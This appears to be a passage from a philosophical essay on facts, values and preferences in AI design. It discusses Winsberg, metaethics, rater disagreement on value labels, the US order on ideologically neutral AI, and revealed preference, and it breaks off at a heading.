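He imagines that you want to cross a road while a truck approaches, and you ask a friend who is an expert on trucks whether it is safe. Her answer depends on the truck's speed and on how she weighs your life against your wish to get across. You might tell her to err on the side of safety. But if she has to choose between two speed detectors, and one gives higher readings, she needs to know *how much* caution you want. She can't assume you want complete safety, because then you would not have asked.

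By values, Winsberg means utilities. His argument has five premises:

1. Values are precise relative weights, and a list of good things does not supply them.
2. People need not be aware of the weights that guide their decisions.
3. The relevant outcomes include every later consequence of a decision, such as a fall from a mountain.
4. Values affect every choice in research, including how to build a model, as well as the final conclusion.
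5. People combine values with degrees of belief in ways that they cannot fully untangle, even in their own case.

An observer can't untangle them either, since the same decision can come from different combinations of belief and value.

Winsberg illustrates the scale of the problem with a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. The modellers divided drinkers into five wealth groups. With ten groups, they could also have seen whether the policy moved wealth from the poorest tenth of the population to the next tenth. Someone who would find that terrible has a reason to use ten groups, while someone who cares mostly about the lives saved might prefer five because the extra detail could distract from a good policy. The choice could also depend on dates, because a person might object to such a transfer in 2024 but accept it in 2054, when she expects less poverty. The model predicted 20,585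 fewer deaths over twenty years, but a reader couldn't learn about any of these preferences from that figure.

This is a convincing argument against a *complete* package. No questionnaire would have asked the public how to weigh every possible transfer in every year. But an incomplete package can still be useful, as Winsberg accepts. If the truck expert values your life 1,234 times as much as your crossing, and you value it 1,269 times as much, you cannot work out exactly what she would have advised with your values, but you can still trust her more than someone whose ratio is 2. In the flood-relief example, Maya could tell the assistant roughly how many needless warnings she would accept to avoid one fraud.

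Researchers can also test whether a hidden preference affects the result. The alcohol modellers were unsure how much of the lost drinking home brew would replace, so they varied the share from 0 to 100 per cent. They could do the same with the number of wealth groups. This would show which choices change the answer and so are worth arguing about, though it would not reveal anyone's values. Winsberg leans towards involving affected people in those choices, but he worries that scientists could not explain the options without bringing in their own values.

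### Atomists and holists

In AI research, this disagreement is also about what researchers owe to other people. *Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2022) divides data scientists into atomists, who believe that facts and values are separate and should stay so, and holists, who believe that they are inseparable and should be. The two groups clashed openly after NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020 began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work.

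Atomists see their job as solving technical puzzles and leave policy-makers to decide how to use the solutions. They fear that researchers who mix in values will end up with dogma, as Soviet science did. Holists see themselves as stewards who have a duty to the public because they understand the technology better than most citizens. They fear rule by unaccountable experts who treat prediction and control as neutral goals.

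Each side has a reasonable case. Atomists complain of reviewers who reject a paper on explaining language models because the model it examines is unfair, even though the method is meant to expose such faults. They are less persuasive when they argue that technology is neutral because a car can take a patient to hospital or run someone over. Dupré points out that physics helps engineers build particular kinds of nuclear power station without prescribing one, and that these kinds are more or less safe, efficient or ugly. The engineers therefore face questions of value before anyone switches a station on.

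The labels also combine questions that can be answered separately. Researchers may agree with Douglas that value judgements run throughout their work and still want an elected body to decide how heavily a miss should count. Others may think that facts and values separate cleanly and still refuse to build a system for prisons. Greene and colleagues give a historical and conceptual account, so they do not show how often people hold these views together. One of them is mostly an atomist, one is mostly a holist and one is a moderate.

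Their paper also contains two claims that both camps could easily classify as fact or value. Nearly all data scientists agree that a model cannot minimise two sources of error, bias and variance, at the same time. Presumably fewer would agree that a model's accuracy matters more than people's ability to understand it.

### Sorting claims in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, distort her value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. After a quick screening, a Claude model rated the remaining conversations on each count, from "none" to "severe". The researchers therefore had to give the model written rules for separating claims about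 reality from value judgements, including in less clear-cut cases.

The rules draw the line between what is and what ought to be, and give examples of what an assistant might tell a user:

| Statement | Category in the rules |
|---|---|
| "You're burned out" | Reality |
| "You deserve better treatment" | Value judgement |
| "You're a narcissist" | Reality |
| "You're selfish" | Value judgement |

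The first pair is fairly easy, since a doctor could examine someone for burnout but not for what she deserves. The second pair is much harder. "Narcissist" can be a diagnosis or an insult, and "selfish" both describes and condemns how a person behaves. The rules classify one of these thick terms as fact and the other as value.

Claims of "abuse" appear in both the value category and the reality category. The rules treat "She systematically abused you for two years" as a value judgement when the assistant introduces it. Among the summaries of conversations that the model rated, one in the value category describes an assistant that called a spouse's behaviour "abuse" and "gaslighting", and one in the reality category describes an assistant that confirmed "textbook abuse" and "gaslighting" in a marriage. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because such a claim can be wrong about what happened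 and also impose a moral verdict. For claims about spiritual matters, the rules tell the model to use both categories when both elements are present, and the same instruction would suit thick terms such as "abuse".

To check the model's ratings, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which cover the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors such as dependence on the assistant. The model gave the same rating in 74.29 per cent of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96.29 per cent, though the latter is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Both figures measure agreement about severity, so a person and a model could agree that a conversation was severe in both categories and still disagree about which category a particular sentence belonged in. Because there was only one labeller, the figures also cannot show how far people agree with each other. In a direct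 test, several people would sort the same sentences independently, with "both" as a permitted answer.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual distortion. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and detected no distorted value judgements, though they warn that some may still have occurred. A reader can often recognise a false belief by checking it against the facts, but can recognise an inauthentic value judgement only by knowing what the user really values, which a transcript seldom shows.

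### What a designer can still keep apart

A designer can record an observation separately from the thick term that someone bases on it. "Visited her father every Sunday" belongs in one field and "devoted daughter" in another, along with the rule for using "devoted" and the name of whoever chose the rule. Calling Maya devoted adds a claim about her motives as well as a favourable judgement, since she might visit out of affection, duty or self-interest.

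For warnings and other yes-or-no decisions, the designer can store the probability, the two costs and the name of the person who set them. Maya can then change the costs without retraining the part of the system that estimates fraud. The designer should also write down how the labellers treated doubtful cases, and run the system again with those cases labelled the other way. Many smaller choices will remain undocumented, for the reasons Winsberg gives, but these steps would catch the choices that make a large difference.

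One can also record where the value premise behind a piece of advice came from. The rules in *Who's in Charge?* contrast two recommendations. "Take the X job because you said you value stability" relies on something the user has said. "Take the X job because it pays more" assumes that pay should come first, and the assistant has supplied that premise unless the user has said so.

These records would make it easier to tell what a disagreement is about. If Maya objects when her profile calls her stingy, she may mean that the log is wrong about her egg purchases, that buying cheap eggs is a poor test of stinginess, or that there is nothing wrong with being careful about money. A receipt could settle only the first of these complaints.

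## Whether value claims can be true, and for whom

If a friend says Maya's care with money is a fault and Maya disagrees, her receipts can't show who is right. Many people would say that nothing can, because the matter is subjective. But "subjective" has at least three meanings, and a claim can be subjective in one sense but not the others.

### Three senses of "subjective"

A claim is attitude-dependent if its truth depends on what somebody feels, wants or accepts. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) discusses an example, the proposal that the truth of a claim about what is delicious depends on both the food and a person the claim does not mention. A claim is variable if the right answer differs from person to person. A claim is beyond criticism if nobody could have a good reason to think someone else's answer mistaken.

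Money is attitude-dependent but hardly variable. A banknote has value only because people accept it, yet it buys the same amount for every customer in a shop. A tourist who tries to pay with a withdrawn note has made a mistake. Taste seems to be both attitude-dependent and variable, but people can still criticise judgements of taste. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel describes Bob, who thinks the actress Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling. If Bob has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, seeing her picture again may show him that he was wrong. So even if beauty depends entirely on attitudes, some opinions about it can be mistaken.

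### Realism and error theory

Moral realists hold that some value claims are true, and that thinking otherwise would not make them false. The best argument for realism starts from the way people use moral words. In *The Fact/Value Distinction and the Social Sciences*, Jacobs (2013) follows the philosopher Philippa Foot in arguing that a favourable feeling is not enough to use a word like "courage" competently. A speaker must also recognise what makes an act deserve the word, so facts about the act can show whether the judgement is sound. Realism also explains how people can discover that their moral views were wrong, as some defenders of slavery did.

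The main difficulty is saying what kind of fact a moral fact would be. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that ordinary moral talk presupposes objective values, but none exist. On this view, known as error theory, "Stealing is wrong" is no truer than "Stealing is right". Mackie thought objective values would be "queer", because they would have to contain a demand for action, and people would need a special faculty to detect them.

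Jacobs replies that people need only their ordinary abilities to recognise that something is a reason for acting. He also draws on John McDowell, who argues that a property can, like colour, depend on human sensibility and still be objective. A tomato is red only in relation to creatures with a certain kind of eyesight, but someone who calls it blue is mistaken. The comparison helps less where sensibilities differ, because there is no agreed test for a normal sense of thrift as there is for normal colour vision. Realism about taste is even harder to believe. MacFarlane points out that if deliciousness were a wholly objective property, most people would have to be "taste-blind".

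Error theory has its own problem, because it implies that even "It is wrong to torture children for fun" is not true. Most people are more certain of that sentence than of any theory about what exists. Mackie also relied on a claim about what ordinary speakers presuppose, and psychologists can test that claim.

### Expressivism and one inference

Expressivists hold that a moral sentence expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact. In A. J. Ayer's early version, someone who says that stealing is wrong is only showing disapproval of it, and what she says is neither true nor false. The view explains why moral opinions so often move people to act, and it does not require the world to contain strange moral properties.

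Its main difficulty is the Frege–Geach problem, named after the logician Gottlob Frege and the philosopher Peter Geach, which concerns moral sentences that occur inside longer ones. Maya might reason:

1. Neglecting one's father is wrong.
2. If neglecting one's father is wrong, then encouraging one's brother to neglect him is wrong.
3. So encouraging one's brother to neglect him is wrong.

This argument is plainly valid. When Maya asserts line 1, she expresses disapproval of neglect. In line 2 the same words come after "if", and a person could accept line 2 without disapproving of neglect. On Ayer's theory, the words therefore seem to change meaning between the two lines. That would make the argument invalid, like "This is a bank, and if this is a bank it lends money, so it lends money" when the first "bank" means the side of a river and the second means a lender.

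Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, suggested that line 2 expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of neglect without disapproving of encouraging it. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but rejects line 3 then has the combination she disapproves of. That is a fault, but it may not be a contradiction. A dieter who eats a cake she disapproves of eating, for example, has not contradicted herself. Expressivists have since developed more elaborate logics, but philosophers still disagree about whether any of them works.

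Blackburn's theory also shows that a view based on attitudes can leave morality open to criticism. As Jacobs explains it, morality depends on human sensibility but not on the responses people happen to have in a particular case. Someone who approves of a cruel act can therefore be mistaken.

### Speaker subjectivism and relativism

Speaker subjectivists think that value claims state facts about the speaker. On this view, "Matisse is better than Picasso" states the same fact as "I prefer Matisse to Picasso". The theory easily explains how two people can give opposite verdicts without either being wrong. It would also suit the designer of a value profile, since each of Maya's value claims would state a fact about Maya.

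Kölbel objects to speaker subjectivism with an example about changing one's mind. Suppose that on Monday he believes that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. On Tuesday he looks at more paintings, and by Wednesday he no longer thinks Matisse is better. He now regards his old belief about Matisse as false but his old belief about his preference as true, because he did prefer Matisse on Monday. Speaker subjectivism implies that both beliefs were true. People evidently treat "better" and "preferred by me" as different, as Moore's open question also suggests.

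Relativists keep the content of the claim the same for everybody and let its truth vary. Philosophers of language already evaluate claims at a possible world *w*, a complete way that things might be. A relativist evaluates them at a pair ⟨*w*, *s*⟩, where *s* is a standard. Suppose, crudely, that a comedy is good if the audience laughs often enough. Let *L(w)* be the number of laughs in world *w*, and let *k*ₛ be the number that standard *s* requires. Then:

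$$\text{"The film is good" is true at } \langle w, s\rangle \text{ if and only if } L(w) \ge k_s$$

Ana's standard requires 20 laughs and Ben's requires 40. If the audience laughed 30 times, "The film is good" is true at the actual world and Ana's standard, and false at the actual world and Ben's. The claim's truth still depends on the facts, so if Ben dozed off and the audience actually laughed 45 times, he is wrong by his own standard when he says that the film isn't good.

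MacFarlane (2005) points out that adding a standard to the formula is not enough to make someone a relativist about truth in any interesting sense. A relativist must also explain how the standard works, and in particular whose standard counts. Kölbel holds that a person makes a mistake when she believes something that is not true from her own perspective. Other relativists use the standard of whoever is assessing the claim, so Ana's remark is accurate when Ana assesses it and inaccurate when Ben does.

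### The argument from faultless disagreement

A common argument for relativism begins with a dispute such as Ana and Ben's:

1. Ana believes that the film is good and Ben believes that it is not, so they disagree.
2. Neither of them is mistaken.
3. So the truth of "The film is good" is relative to a standard.

Kölbel sets out a short proof that explains the step to line 3. If the film is good, Ben believes something untrue, and if it is not, Ana does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. Without relative truth, lines 1 and 2 therefore cannot both be right. Kölbel avoids the proof's conclusion by counting a belief as a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective.

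Speaker subjectivists reject line 1. On their view, Ana has reported that she likes the film and Ben has reported that he doesn't, and both reports can be true. But then it is odd for Ben to answer Ana with "No, it isn't."

Realists reject line 2 and say that either Ana or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. They can soften this with a distinction that Wright (2021) draws in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* between having a false belief and forming a belief badly. Ana and Ben may both have watched attentively and reasoned well, even though one of them is wrong. Kölbel finds it unclear why anyone should call a method flawless if a fully informed person can follow it perfectly and still get the wrong answer about a film.

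Iacona, in *Faultless or Disagreement*, sees no reason to think that any one dispute is both faultless and a disagreement. If he is right, line 3 has nothing to explain. In his example, two wine connoisseurs taste a Barolo and a Barbaresco that cost €100 each. They prefer different bottles and soon change the subject. Neither seems to be at fault, but they hardly seem to disagree either. Then a friend arrives with a €0.99 boxed wine and says the Barolo is no better. The connoisseurs argue with him because they think he is wrong. Iacona concludes that "This is better" sometimes means "I like it more" and sometimes means something like "A normal taster would prefer it". If both speakers mean the first, neither is at fault but they don't disagree, whereas if both mean the second, they disagree and one of them is wrong.

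Relativism may not be able to show that two people can disagree without either being mistaken. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, imagines that Tim finds stewed rhubarb delicious and Paul does not. If an onlooker must assess both opinions by her own taste, she cannot say even-handedly that neither man is mistaken. *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism* gives a relativist account of why such people still disagree, since both can accept that if one assertion is accurate, the other is not. But this account does not show that neither person is mistaken.

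Iacona's objection is the strongest, because it explains the evidence without a new theory of truth. The weaker claim that Ana and Ben may each have judged correctly by their own standards is still defensible, and supporters of any of these theories can accept it.

### Matters of taste and moral claims

Kölbel argues that it would make no sense to require everyone to agree about taste. People who find sardines tasty should normally be inclined to eat them, and whether that inclination is appropriate depends on their individual constitutions. This reason does not extend to "It is wrong to torture prisoners", because the prisoner's suffering does not depend on the torturer's constitution or moral standard. The torturer also imposes his standard on someone who does not share it, whereas people who disagree about sardines can each eat what they like. A relativist can still condemn the torturer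 by her own standard, but she has to explain why moral disputes seem to call for further argument when disputes about sardines do not.

Ordinary people treat some value claims as more objective than others. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, gave participants statements about science, morality, social convention and taste. They asked whether each statement was true, false or a matter of opinion, and whether someone who disagreed had to be mistaken. Participants treated moral statements as far more objective than statements of taste, and nearly as objective as scientific ones. But this varied by issue, and they treated robbery as a much more objective matter than abortion. Sarkissian and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, found that people were more willing to say that both sides in a moral disagreement could be right when they came from very different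 cultures.

These results count against Mackie's assumption that ordinary moral talk always presupposes objective values, but they cannot show whether such values exist. The answers are also hard to interpret, since someone who says neither side is mistaken may mean only that both have been reasonable.

### When people label the same thing differently

This problem arises in practice when designers ask people to label data for an evaluative property, such as whether a comment is rude. If three out of five people call a comment rude, a designer who stores the majority label treats the other two as mistaken. That is right if they misread the comment, but if they have a different standard of rudeness, the label records only the majority's standard.

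Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, measured how much people differ when they look for values in social media posts. They used the nineteen Schwartz values, a standard psychological list of basic values that originally had ten entries. A browser extension installed by 281 American users of X collected posts from their feeds. Then 1,079 people, after training and a short test, each rated 30 posts, scoring all nineteen values from 0 to 6. This produced 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts. For the post "Not all disabilities are visible!", every rater saw concern for others' equality and none saw tradition, but they differed widely over humility.

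To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the nineteen values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people's ratings | 0.260 |
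| GPT-4o, further trained on labels with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The further-trained model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The low figures exaggerate the disagreement. If two people see almost no values in a post, and each gives a single point to a different value, their correlation is slightly negative although they nearly agree. The researchers also had to leave out cases where both people gave only zeros, although these are cases of perfect agreement. They therefore recommend using the figures for comparison and not as absolute measures.

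The adjusted model is the best evidence that some of the disagreement is not just carelessness. It used a person's answers to 25 calibration questions to predict her ratings of other posts, and random slips would not have improved those predictions. For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly people held a value also predicted how readily they saw it in posts. But adjusting the model to each person only raised its score from 0.294 to 0.334, a much smaller gain than the one from training it on shared labels. A stable difference could also come from a stable misunderstanding of a word like "humility". The study was about which values a post expresses, so it does not show how far people disagree about what is valuable.

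A designer could distinguish mistakes from differences in standards by showing raters the same post again some weeks later. If a rater changes her answer, she probably made a mistake the first time. If she keeps it and can explain what she counts as humility, she probably has a different standard. Her label should be stored with her name or an anonymous code, because it is true or false only relative to that standard.

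### Whether truths about values fit together

A language model might try to correct bad labels by checking them against everything else it has learned. Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, attributes this hope to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has spoken of a "simple web of truth" into which lies do not fit. The hope is reasonable in many factual domains. For example, if a three-by-three grid contains exactly one cross, and the cross is not in the first row, the third row, or the right-hand cell of the second row, then it is not in the third column. A model could work out that last fact without ever having seen it.

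Queloz argues that truths about values may offer less help of this kind:

1. A model can use known truths to fill gaps and correct errors to the extent that truths in a domain are consistent and follow from one another.
2. If value pluralists are right, there are many distinct values, they can conflict, and no common unit measures them all.
3. Truths about values then need not form a consistent and connected whole.
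4. So a model can rely less on coherence when it learns about values.

Unlike conflicting beliefs about geography, conflicting beliefs about values can both be true. Someone who lies to protect a friend's feelings may correctly believe that honesty counts against the lie and that kindness counts for it. She may still regret the dishonesty after deciding to lie. A model of her values that removed either belief for the sake of consistency would be less accurate.

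The argument depends on pluralism, which utilitarians reject because they measure everything by well-being. Even for a pluralist, it casts more doubt on the connections between truths than on their consistency. "Honesty counts against the lie" and "Kindness counts for it" can both be true, just as a bag can be heavy for a child and light for an adult. The pluralist lacks a rule for getting from these two considerations to a verdict, but can still draw some inferences, including the one about Maya's brother.

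Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that lists the values bearing on a situation and scores their relevance. Its developers trained it on text from GPT-4, so the scores reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention each value. Queloz thinks such a list can remind people of considerations they have missed. But he argues that even a model that reliably predicted what people find relevant could not decide what matters most to the person who has to act. If Maya decided always to follow an assistant's advice, she would still have to decide whether to act now or later, and how. She could delegate those decisions too, so the example shows only that she must decide how much to delegate.

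### The US order on truth-seeking and neutral models

The American government has written a division between facts and values into its rules for buying AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July, tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when users seek factual information or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the latter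 condition by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* in December 2025 to explain how agencies should apply the order. It requires agencies to request a vendor's usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

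In October 2026 two agencies applied the order differently. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that contractors had complained to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, that they could not guarantee a model's neutrality. The agency then dropped its draft ban on partisan or ideological judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Its contract clause now requires "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately, but the government may still test them for "unsolicited ideological content". *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause took effect on 19 October and that formal rulemaking is to follow. The Pentagon kept both principles. *Pentagon issues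 guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October stating that compliance is mandatory and supplying template contract language.

The order assumes in at least two places that facts and values divide cleanly. Its truth-seeking principle applies to requests for factual information or analysis, but a user who asks whether a past regime was cruel wants both a description and a judgement, because "cruel" is a thick term. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it associates with DEI, but parts of these ideas can be tested against evidence. For example, researchers can test whether employers respond differently to identical applications under different names, and a model might have to use the concept of bias to answer truthfully about the results.

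The neutrality principle allows some value judgements, so an official applying it has to decide which ones are contested enough to count as ideological. Few people would now call "slavery was wrong" partisan, but many would have in 1850. OMB partly recognises the problem in its guidance, which lets agencies ask how a model responds when information is "subject to individual interpretation". The permission to disclose judgements is easier to apply, because a user can see a stated value premise and reject it. GSA's tests for ideological content raise the labelling problem again, because someone has to decide which answers count as ideological. If the labellers have different political standards, a majority label will record the standard of the larger group.

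## The difference between choosing something and valuing it

People who disagree about whether thrift is a virtue can still agree on whether Maya values it, because that is a fact about her. Her log is evidence of what she values, but it records only what she did, and people do many things they don't value.

### Choice, desire, preference and valuing

To choose something is to take it when one could have taken something else. To desire it is to feel drawn to it, whether or not one acts. A person can do both without valuing the thing, because she may not endorse her desire for it. A preference ranks one thing above another, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of ranking: what a person tends to choose, what she likes more, and what she judges better all things considered. "Maya prefers videos to novels" may be true in the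 first sense and false in the third.

Suppose the city cut Maya's bus route in the spring. She drives to work because the only alternative is a ninety-minute walk, and she would sell the car if the bus came back. She chooses to drive, but she has little desire to and doesn't value it. Around nine in the evening she badly wants to watch videos, and by midnight she wishes she hadn't. She buys the cheapest eggs because she cares about the price, but she doesn't know how the hens live and might pay more if she did. On some Sundays she would much rather stay in bed, but she goes to her father's because she values looking after him. The log is consistent with all of this, but it is also consistent with her loving driving, being proud of her taste in videos and visiting her father because she is bored.

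### What Samuelson claimed in 1938

The economist Paul Samuelson wanted to explain what shoppers buy without assuming anything about what goes on in their heads. Economists had explained demand by utility, which nobody could observe. Samuelson instead assumed that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she will not buy the second at other prices if she can still afford the first. From this he derived much of the standard theory of demand. The name "revealed preference" came later, for the idea that her purchase reveals that she ranks the first basket above the second.

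Samuelson did not offer this as a theory of what is good for people. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) quotes his warning that nothing in his paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", the study of what makes people better off. The theory can help a grocer predict how many eggs Maya will buy when the price rises, but Samuelson did not intend it to help her assistant judge whether cheap eggs are good for her.

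Economists and designers went on to use choices as a measure of benefit anyway, and they had a serious reason:

1. People usually know better than outsiders what is good for their own lives.
2. Their choices are the best evidence of what they think is good for their own lives.
3. So anyone who wants to help them without imposing other values on them should go by their choices.

Edelman accepts the first premise and rejects the second, but still sees considerable merit in choices. Choices settle trade-offs that people leave open when they talk about their priorities, and they cover every part of life, from morality to whims. People can make them without being introspective or eloquent, and they leave receipts and voting records that others can check. Maya would be right to be angry if an assistant replaced her eggs with more expensive ones because its designer disapproved of her shopping.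 That is a reason not to overrule her, but the assistant could still ask her what she thinks.

### Objections to reading values off choices

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is upset when the second takes the large one. When the second boy asks which apple he would have taken, the first says, "The smaller one, of course", and the second points out that this is the apple he got. The first boy's annoyance makes sense only if he would have taken the small apple out of politeness while wanting the large one. Sen calls this kind of motive "commitment", which leads a person to knowingly choose something that is worse for her own welfare than another option she has. Maya's Sundays may also be an example of commitment.

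Defenders of revealed preference reply that preferences need not be selfish. If Maya visits her father, then she prefers visiting him, all things considered. This use of the word is consistent, and harmless when the aim is to predict where she will be on Sunday. But it saves the theory by giving up the inference designers want to make, from what Maya chooses to what makes her better off.

False beliefs cause a different problem. If Maya thinks that all hens in her country live outdoors, buying cheap eggs does not show that she ranks a saving above the hens' welfare. Critics have concluded that economists cannot infer preferences from choices without assuming something about beliefs, and that a theory meant to avoid mental states therefore fails. In "In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory" (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma grants that economists must describe the options as the chooser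 sees them, which takes some assumptions about the chooser's mind. But she argues that they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern in choices. On this approach, Maya chose "cheap eggs from outdoor hens" over "expensive eggs from outdoor hens", which does not show how she would choose if she knew that some hens were caged.

This is a convincing defence of revealed preference as a method in economics. It creates extra work for Maya's assistant, because her log lists products and prices but not her beliefs about them.

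Missing options can mislead an observer just as badly. In an earlier draft, Edelman (2021) describes Carla, who buys a car because there is no local transit. Her purchase then counts as a preference for cars. Alex would like to move to another city, but only if his friends come too. They all stay, and so have "revealed" a preference for staying. A defender can answer that a choice only ranks the options a person had. On this reading, Maya's 26 drives show that she ranks driving above a long walk. A designer could record the available options beside each choice, which would work well for the bus. It would not help with Alex, because "move together" was never an option he could choose alone.

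Edelman also mentions Dan, who does something under social pressure and later regrets it. Perhaps Dan did it to get his friends' approval. If so, a system that learns from the episode should predict that he would act differently when nobody is watching, and it needs data on who was present.

Habits are harder to judge because many begin with careful thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research that explains habit as a way to save the effort of planning each action anew. Maya's monthly gift to flood relief may be a bank order she set up after a week of comparing charities, in which case it is good evidence of what she valued that week. She may also have forgotten about it. Six identical payments are equally consistent with both explanations, but if she refused to cancel after a reminder from the bank, that would support the first.

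### Frankfurt and Watson on whose desire it is

If choices are weak evidence of what a person values, we need an account of what valuing is. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people differ from most other creatures in having desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One is happy with his craving, while the other wants to resist it and feels defeated when he gives in. A record of doses would be the same for both men. They differ in what Frankfurt called second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that leads to action.

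On this account, a log would need to record Maya's attempts to manage her own desires. She might set a 30-minute limit on the video app on Monday, switch it off on Tuesday night and set it again on Wednesday morning. Nobody limits a desire they are content with unless someone else has asked them to. A log could contain this evidence because it is behavioural, but Maya would still have to explain why she set the limit.

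Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire. Maya might want to be free of her wish to watch videos merely because a magazine has made her ashamed of it, and it is unclear why this second desire should represent her when the first does not. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify herself with a desire decisively, so that no further question arises for her, but this comes close to assuming what he needed to explain.

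Watson's own proposal was to separate wanting from valuing. What a person values depends on her judgements about what is good or worth doing, and these can differ from what motivates her. He imagined a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no good in doing this, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. On this view, a log would have to record Maya's considered judgements, preferably with reasons and from a calm moment, such as a note that she wants her evenings for reading because she misses it.

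Watson himself later conceded a weakness in such notes, which is that people can judge a thing valuable without caring about it. Maya may sincerely believe that opera is a great art and never think of going. The note is then accurate, but she does not value opera. Valuing something seems to require both judging it valuable and caring about it, so a designer should look for both.

### Lewis on desiring to desire

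In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis put Frankfurt's structure to a different use, proposing that to value something is to desire to desire it. Maya desires the videos but does not desire to desire them, so she doesn't value them. Lewis then defined a value as something we are disposed to desire to desire under ideal conditions, which means when we imagine it as fully and vividly as possible.

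His definition explains how Maya could be wrong about eggs. She has no desire to care about hens, but she has never pictured a hen's life. If she spent an afternoon at a cage farm and then wished she minded more, that wish would be evidence about what she values, and her earlier purchases would count for little. A log would have to record her second-order desires before and after such visits. Even those records would be only a sample, because the definition concerns what she would feel after imagining *everything* relevant. No one has imagined all of that, so a designer who claims to know the result is guessing.

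Lewis's definition also depends on how "we" would react after fully imagining something. If groups of people would react differently, the definition gives a different answer for each group, which again raises the question of whose standard counts. This is less of a problem for a profile of one person, because only her reactions matter.

### Values as criteria used in choosing

Charles Taylor argued in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) that the number of levels of desire matters less than the kind of comparison a person makes. Someone choosing between a holiday in the north and one in the south may just ask which she feels like. Taylor called this weak evaluation. In strong evaluation, she judges the desires themselves as better or worse in kind, using words such as "brave", "petty" or "degrading", most of which are thick terms. Maya might skip a visit to her father because the road is icy, which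 is a weak evaluation, but she would be making a strong one if she refused to skip a visit because staying away after their quarrel would be cowardly. To find strong evaluations, one would have to record the words she used to describe her options to herself, as well as the option she took.

Edelman turns this idea into a set of interview questions. The proposal starts from the observation that people assemble their options before they choose among them. Someone who makes a witty remark at work has usually been looking for witty things to say, and so has not been looking for kind or candid ones. Edelman calls such a habit of looking an attentional policy, and reserves the word "value" for policies like being honest with friends because honesty seems part of what a good friendship is. A driver who watches the road to avoid crashing, or an employee who tries to speak precisely because the boss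 fires people who are imprecise, has an attentional policy that is not a value in this sense.

The interviewer can test both steps. To find out whether Maya looks for ways to be honest, he asks which honest remarks she considered in recent conversations, including those she did not make. A person with this policy should be able to list several and know when the policy does not apply. Then he asks how she would feel if a clone could be honest for her. Most drivers would gladly let a clone watch the road, but few people would send one to be honest with their friends. He can also ask her to imagine her reasons for being honest gone, one at a time. If she would stop being honest once it no longer brought her useful advice, honesty was a means to an end.

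Asking these questions about the log would distinguish between several motives Maya might have. If she visits her father only to keep the peace with her brother, she would accept a clone. To show the difference, a record would have to include the options she noticed and rejected, along with her answers to these questions. Edelman thinks purchase data might sometimes be enough, since a person who shops by price leaves a different record from one who shops by quality.

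The proposal also covers choices made under pressure. Janet takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because her children need to eat, and says that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. According to Edelman, if that value had guided her search, she would have found many different ways to act on it. If she looked only for a job that paid, Edelman would not count her acceptance as an expression of her values. This seems too harsh, since she may have had no time for a wide search precisely because she takes responsibility seriously. Edelman admits that the method requires more introspection than counting choices does and is much harder to verify. The 2021 draft describes no trial of the method, and the appendix meant for a sample interview is marked "to be done".

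### Wanting and liking

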